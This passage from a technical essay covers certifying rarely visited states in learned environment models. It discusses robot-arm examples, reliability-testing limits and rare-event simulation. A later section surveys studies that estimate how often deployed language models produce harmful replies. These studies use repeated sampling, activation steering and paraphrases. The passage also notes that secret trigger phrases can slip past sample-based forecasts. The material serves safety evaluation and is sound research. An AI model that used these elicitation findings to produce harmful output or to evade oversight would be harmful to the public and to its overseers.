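All of these methods need to know when two observations come from the same state. Raw camera images almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every image appears once and the Good–Turing estimate is close to 1. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method by counting observations with no other observation nearby, which estimates how often the next image will be unlike all earlier ones. But a new television picture could make an image look very different even if the arm has not moved, and an image of a new latent state could closely resemble an earlier image.

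Counting decoded states can make the estimate too low or too high. If the decoder assigns R's images to the failed state, R never appears as a state seen once, and the estimate can be zero however often the agent visits R. If the decoder instead gives 1 image in 1,000 its own label, 10,000 images produce ten false singletons, nearly as many as the 12 in the vehicle example. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a decoder that is right 99.9% of the time can still get most of the singletons wrong.

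The fresh test for one policy still works, however poor the decoder is, if something else can recognize a new state. For example, a person could check the images from 299 fresh episodes. If every arm position is on the list, the 1% limit holds for that policy.

The escape certificate is much more fragile. Suppose the decoder merges the fifth prefix state and the failed state in the same layer into one entry, and the agent always reaches this entry through the failed state. It tries each action 7,378 times and always arrives in the next failed state. The entry looks well sampled, q̂ is zero, and the calculation gives a limit of 1% for every policy. But a policy that plays the correct sequence passes through the merged entry and enters an unlisted state in every episode.

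RF-UCRL and autonomous exploration have the same weakness, because an entry that merges a common state with a rare one counts the visits to both together. PCID's guarantee would rule out such mergers, but only if its separability condition holds and a lower bound on η_min is known. The escape certificate was meant to avoid needing that bound.

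## Rare but dangerous states in safety verification

The escape certificate allowed every policy up to a 1% chance of entering an unlisted state. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome there is a lost reward, but not if the arm could strike a bystander. Harm may have no upper limit, and a small risk per episode adds up over a deployment.

### From one episode to a whole deployment

A threshold ε chosen to limit lost reward works because an episode's total reward is bounded, so omitting S states reduces expected reward by at most S·ε. If entering an omitted state once does as much harm as C perfect episodes do good, the expected loss can reach about S·ε·C. With 22 states and an accepted loss of 0.01 per episode, ε has to be about 0.00045 if C is 1 and about 0.00000045 if C is 1,000. C is unknown for an omitted state because nobody knows what happens there.

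The algorithm of Barnea and colleagues cuts off a state if the estimated probability of reaching it at a given step is below Δ/(2H²S), where Δ is the accepted loss of reward, and sends the agent from there to an artificial sink. With S = 22 states, H = 10 steps and Δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.000023, and a policy in the learned model can end up in the sink in up to 0.5% of episodes. Even if each of those episodes lost the full reward of 10, the average loss would be only 0.05. Over ten million episodes, however, the model would fail to describe the outcome of up to 50,000.

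Suppose the deployed policy enters an unlisted state with probability at most one in a million per episode. The expected number of entries in ten million episodes is then at most ten. By the rule of three, supporting this residual probability by observation alone takes about three million episodes without a discovery. The table gives the same calculation for smaller residuals, with 95% confidence in the last column.

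| Residual per episode | Expected entries in 10 million episodes | Chance of at least one | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 3 billion |

At one minute per episode, a single arm would need almost six years to complete the test in the first row and about 5,700 years for the one in the last. A hundred arms could finish the first test in three weeks if they all worked under deployment conditions. If one test episode entered an unlisted state, the first test would require about 4.7 million episodes instead of three million.

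### Ultra-high reliability

The same arithmetic applies to testing safety-critical software. The usual target for a catastrophic failure in a civil aircraft is at most one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993) conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot feasibly quantify reliability at this level.

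They also reject two apparent shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs, but they still require too much testing. Fault-tolerant software runs several separately written versions of a program. If two versions failed independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But joint failures would be so rare that no feasible test could confirm the independence. Two separately trained decoders have the same problem, since both may assign R's images to the failed state.

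According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

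Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if failure-free operation is the only evidence, a system has roughly an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. With a uniform prior for the failure probability, three million episodes without a failure give only a 23% chance that the next ten million will also be failure-free.

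The natural reply is that engineers have other evidence, such as the design itself, proofs about parts of it, and experience with similar products. As in the earlier Bayesian formula, let w be the prior probability that no unlisted state exists, now judged from such evidence, and let p be the unknown chance per episode of entering one otherwise. After n clean test episodes, the chance of at least one entry in the next N is

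(1 − w)·E[(1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(n+N)] / (w + (1 − w)·E[(1 − p)^n]),

where E is the average over the prior for p. With w = 0.9, n = 3 million and N = 10 million, the result is at most about 5%, whatever that prior is. Without any testing it could be 10%. With w = 0.99, the figures are 0.5% and 1%. Testing only halves the worst case here, and the rest of the assurance comes from w.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence counts, but they doubt that it can justify claims as strong as one failure per billion hours. The argument from such evidence is even weaker for an explored environment, because engineers designed the arm but not its surroundings, and an unlisted state may depend on the room, objects or people there.

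### An artificial unsafe state

A safety check can take the residual into account by treating everything unknown as a failure.

1. For every listed state s and action a, calculate an upper limit u(s, a) on the probability of a successor that the model lacks. For pairs that the agent has hardly tried, set u(s, a) = 1.
2. Add an artificial state ⊥ to the model and label it unsafe. Let every pair lead there with probability u(s, a), and reduce the probabilities of the known successors in proportion. If those probabilities are themselves uncertain, send their total possible error to ⊥ as well.
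3. Compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state, now including ⊥, either under the policy to be deployed or under the worst policy.

Imagine running the real environment and the enlarged model side by side. The two can be matched so that they agree until the model enters ⊥, which happens no later than the moment the real episode leaves the listed transitions. From then on the model counts a failure, whatever happens in reality. Its failure probability is therefore at least the real one. In terms of the original model,

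P(real failure) ≤ v + r,

where v is the failure probability in the model without ⊥ and r is the residual, here the probability of leaving the known transitions.

The enlarged model can change which policy looks safer. Suppose one route for the arm has a known 0.05% chance of a collision, and its unseen transitions add at most 0.01%. A second route has no known collisions, but the agent has tried it less often, and its unseen transitions could add up to 1%. The second route looks safer in the original model. In the enlarged model, the chance of a collision is at most 0.06% on the first route and 1% on the second, so the first looks safer.

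The bound is also lower when the deployed policy uses few state–action pairs. The policy that plays the sequence to L uses only ten. If u is 0.001 for each, its limit is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. A thousand times more data on those ten pairs would lower it to about 0.001%, regardless of how much data there is on other pairs.

But the bound weakens as episodes get longer. With u = 0.001 at every step, it is 63% after 1,000 steps and more than 99.99% after 10,000. If a system runs forever and u never falls below some positive value, the bound is 1. It is also 1 for the worst policy whenever some policy can reliably reach a pair that the agent has barely tried. Even an informative bound, such as 1% per episode, allows 100,000 failures in ten million episodes.

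A model builder can instead delete the residual. Peper and colleagues do this to prove that a simulated vehicle eventually reaches its goal. They remove the transition from a cell of the model to itself if sampled runs always leave that cell. When all 100 runs leave, their formula guarantees with 90% confidence that the vehicle leaves from at least 97.7% of the cell's starting points. (Their worked example gives 79%, apparently because it uses the number of steps, ten, instead of the number of runs.) After the deletion, the model no longer represents the other 2.3%, which the artificial state would have counted as a possible failure.

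### Guarantees on learned latent models

Some methods learn the latent states, the model and the policy together and provide a formal bound on the model's error. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train a latent policy, which chooses its actions from the latent state alone. They measure the model's error by the transition loss

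L_P = average of D(true next latent state, predicted next latent state),

where D is the total variation distance between the two probability distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. The average is over the latent policy's own stationary distribution, the share of time that this policy spends in each state of the real environment in the long run.

From this they bound the difference between the policy's real probability of success and the one computed in the model, with later successes discounted by a factor γ per step:

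|V_real − V_model| ≤ L_P / (ξ_reset·(1 − γ)).

ξ_reset is the share of steps spent in the reset state, so 1/ξ_reset is the average episode length. With ten-step episodes and γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.1, and a loss of 0.001 gives a bound of 1, which is vacuous. Estimating L_P to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence takes about 150 million steps by their formula. A bound of one in a million would require a loss of one in a billion, and estimating the loss that precisely would take about 10¹⁸ steps.

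The average hides rare states. If a policy starts every episode with a wrong action, it spends about one step in 100,000 in R. Even a completely wrong prediction there adds only about 0.00001 to the loss. Delgrange and colleagues do give a bound for individual states that share a latent state:

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ (L_P/(1 − γ))·(1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)),

where ξ(s) is the share of time spent in s. For R and a loss of 0.0001, the right-hand side is at least 1,000, although the two values lie between 0 and 1.

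States that the latent policy never visits have no weight. This is reasonable for certifying that one policy. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021), an earlier paper in the same line of work, states that its guarantees hold only for the distilled latent policy. Its latent spaces have 9 to 16 bits, or 512 to 65,536 possible states, so that a model checker can handle them. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) also evaluates the loss under the distilled policy before verifying properties in the latent model. If someone later retrains the policy for a new task, the old bound no longer applies.

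Delgrange and colleagues also assume that the decoder perfectly separates bad states from all others. They point out that designers can easily ensure this with a labelling function, as is usual in model checking. This works for dangers the designers have described, such as a collision with a known obstacle, but a danger nobody has thought of has no label, and the latent model may then merge the dangerous state with a harmless one.

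### Discovering danger without causing harm

An agent can list a dangerous state only after entering it, unless someone has described the state beforehand. Estimating R's probability to within about 10% requires the arm to enter R about 100 times, which takes a million episodes. If R is the state in which the arm strikes a bystander, the environment cannot be fully reset, because returning the arm to its starting position does not undo the injury.

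Engineers can replace the bystander with a padded dummy that has a contact sensor, or move the exploration to a simulator. A dummy preserves the arm's mechanics but not the behaviour of people, who may step closer when the arm stops. A simulator contains R only if its builders modelled the cause. If R is caused by a worn gear and the simulator represents a new arm, R has probability zero there, and even a perfect certificate for the simulator will omit it. The difference between simulator and reality then needs its own residual.

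The agent can also avoid any action that looks risky. The certificate remains valid if the unexplored pairs lead to ⊥ with probability 1, but then only policies that avoid those pairs can get a low failure bound. Avoidance works well if the task does not need those pairs. If every route to the goal passes through an untested action, the agent must either test one or give up the task.

### Rare-event simulation

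Importance sampling can estimate a tiny probability with few episodes. An engineer changes the simulator so that the event becomes common, then gives every simulated episode a weight that corrects for the change. If f(ω) is the original probability of episode ω, f′(ω) its probability in the altered simulator, and z(ω) is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/n)·Σ z(ω_i)·f(ω_i)/f′(ω_i).

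For the arm, the engineer could raise the chance of R after a wrong first action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. Each visit to R then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand episodes give about 500 visits and an estimate with a typical error of 3%. Direct simulation would need about ten million episodes for the same accuracy.

However, the engineer had to know which transition to change. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012) developed an algorithm that improves the altered simulator automatically in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, but the first version must already produce at least a few episodes with the event. They also warn that the altered simulator must produce the different ways of reaching the event in roughly the right proportions, not just make the event frequent. Otherwise, the result can look precise but be badly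 wrong.

Suppose the arm can hit a bystander in two ways, one with probability 0.0001 and the other with probability 0.0009, and the engineer knows only the first. Raising the probability of the first to 0.5 in simulation reduces that of the second to about 0.00045. The second never occurs in 64% of simulations with 1,000 episodes. In those simulations, the estimated probability of hitting a bystander is about 0.0001, with an apparent error of 3%, but the true probability is 0.001.

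Another technique, subset simulation, estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It keeps the runs that came closest to the event, starts new runs from them, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so six stages of 10% each can reach an event with probability one in a million. The method needs a way to measure how close a run came. For L, this could be the number of correct actions so far, if the simulator's user could recognize the prefix states. R has no such measure, because it depends on one chance transition that no earlier event makes more likely.

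### States that someone can reach on purpose

A state that rarely occurs in testing can still be easy to reach for someone who knows the trigger. In ten million random episodes, the arm enters L about ten times. If one operator in 1,000 knows the sequence and uses it, the number rises to about 10,000.

Barnea and colleagues' lower bound on parallel exploration uses a similar "hidden key". If the key were 20 actions long, with four choices for each action, a million testers working in parallel would discover only about half of it in one round. An attacker who could see after each attempt how many actions were right would need at most 61 attempts to find all of it. A large test with inputs fixed in advance can therefore miss a state that an attacker with this feedback finds quickly.

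For a system open to attack, the residual under the worst policy matters most. A model checker has an advantage here because it considers every action sequence in the model. If the model includes L and the transitions leading to it, the checker finds L even if no one knows the trigger.

### Rare behaviours of deployed AI models

Language model developers face the same mismatch between testing and deployment, since they test on perhaps thousands of queries and then serve billions. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 estimate how often a model will show a given behaviour in use. They measure how well a small sample can predict rare events, though they do not try to list all latent states.

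In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assign each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. p is informative even when no reply in the test was harmful. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of queries than they tested.

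In the misuse tests, researchers asked Claude models for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes less computation than judging many sampled replies.

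This is useful evidence for behaviours whose probability varies gradually across queries. But Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, with no adaptive attackers, and extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. A secret trigger phrase that works every time may not affect the ten highest scores in a sample that doesn't contain it, so the line would not reveal the danger.

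*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing one reply per query can miss harmful answers that repeated sampling finds. It tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful queries. With one reply per query, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 sampled replies per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Even 10,000 harmless replies to a query would only bound the probability of a harmful reply at about 0.03%.

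They then used importance sampling, altering a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely and weighting the results. This generally matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also showed that the probability depends strongly on wording. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million, but it was 19% for a paraphrase not designed as an attack. A residual measured on one set of wordings can therefore be far too low for another.

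Some methods estimate still lower rates by using specific knowledge of the failure. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) study failures that safety training has made rare. They compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after training, then push the model in the opposite direction until the failure is common. In one example, the model had to compare secret codes without leaking information through the running time. It usually made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, but the altered version failed in 124 of 1,024. From these failures, they calculated how quickly the failure rate changes with the size of the push and extrapolated back to the original model.

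In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of direct measurement. About 1,000 labelled replies were enough to estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The method needs both versions of the model and a failure defined in advance. When a failure could take several forms, amplification did not always reproduce all of them, and estimates by reweighting were sometimes far off. The same problem arises with the arm, which can hit a bystander in two ways.

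The choice of inputs matters as much as the sampling method. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates samples on inputs where models tend to fail, and found that the failure rates of models with more than 99.9% accuracy still differed by a factor of up to 2.4. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of extremely long replies and, in the open-weight models, repetitive ones. They generated the prompts from an artificial distribution, and caution that these probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

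OpenAI tried to make the test inputs more realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers took past user conversations, removed the old model's last reply and generated a new one with the model due for release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports a sample of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any data from real use.

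AlgeriaTech reports that the method's median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors reached about a factor of ten. The method also discovered an unknown misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, so it can find new failures as well as count known ones. But it cannot reliably detect behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a behaviour just below that limit would occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages a day. The researchers found tool use hardest, because replaying an agent's action faithfully can require restoring files or websites that have since changed.

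### The debate over verified world models

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for powerful AI systems. They propose three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The case of L supports their argument because random testing may well miss a state that a verifier would find in a complete model.

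Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such a proof applies only to the model. He argues that, for most serious threats from AI, nobody has a model or measurements detailed enough for the proof to hold in the physical world. The puzzle game that Pan and colleagues studied is a small example. The agent's proofs were valid even when its rules lacked a transition that the real game allowed, so a better verifier would not have helped.

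Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be inexact. It can include uncertainty, even uncertainty that no single probability can express, and it can deliberately allow for more outcomes than really occur. The artificial unsafe state is a simple version of this idea. They also rank ways of obtaining a world model, and place a trained black-box simulator well below models audited by experts or derived from physical laws.

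This answers Dickson's objection only where someone can justify a small residual. If the residual comes from observation, the table at the start of this section applies to the world model as it does to direct testing, and a proof cannot reduce the number of clean episodes needed. Knowledge of the mechanism can justify a small residual with fewer episodes. For example, once a mechanical stop rules out certain transitions, a verifier can check millions of action sequences that nobody has time to test.

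The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems with few, well-understood connections to their surroundings, such as a robot arm in a locked cage. For a language model that talks to the public, the world model would have to include how people react to what they read. Nobody has a finite list of the states this would add, or a defensible value of u(s, a) for any of them. Setting every unknown value to 1 would keep the proof valid, but the certified failure probability would be close to 1 for almost any useful policy.
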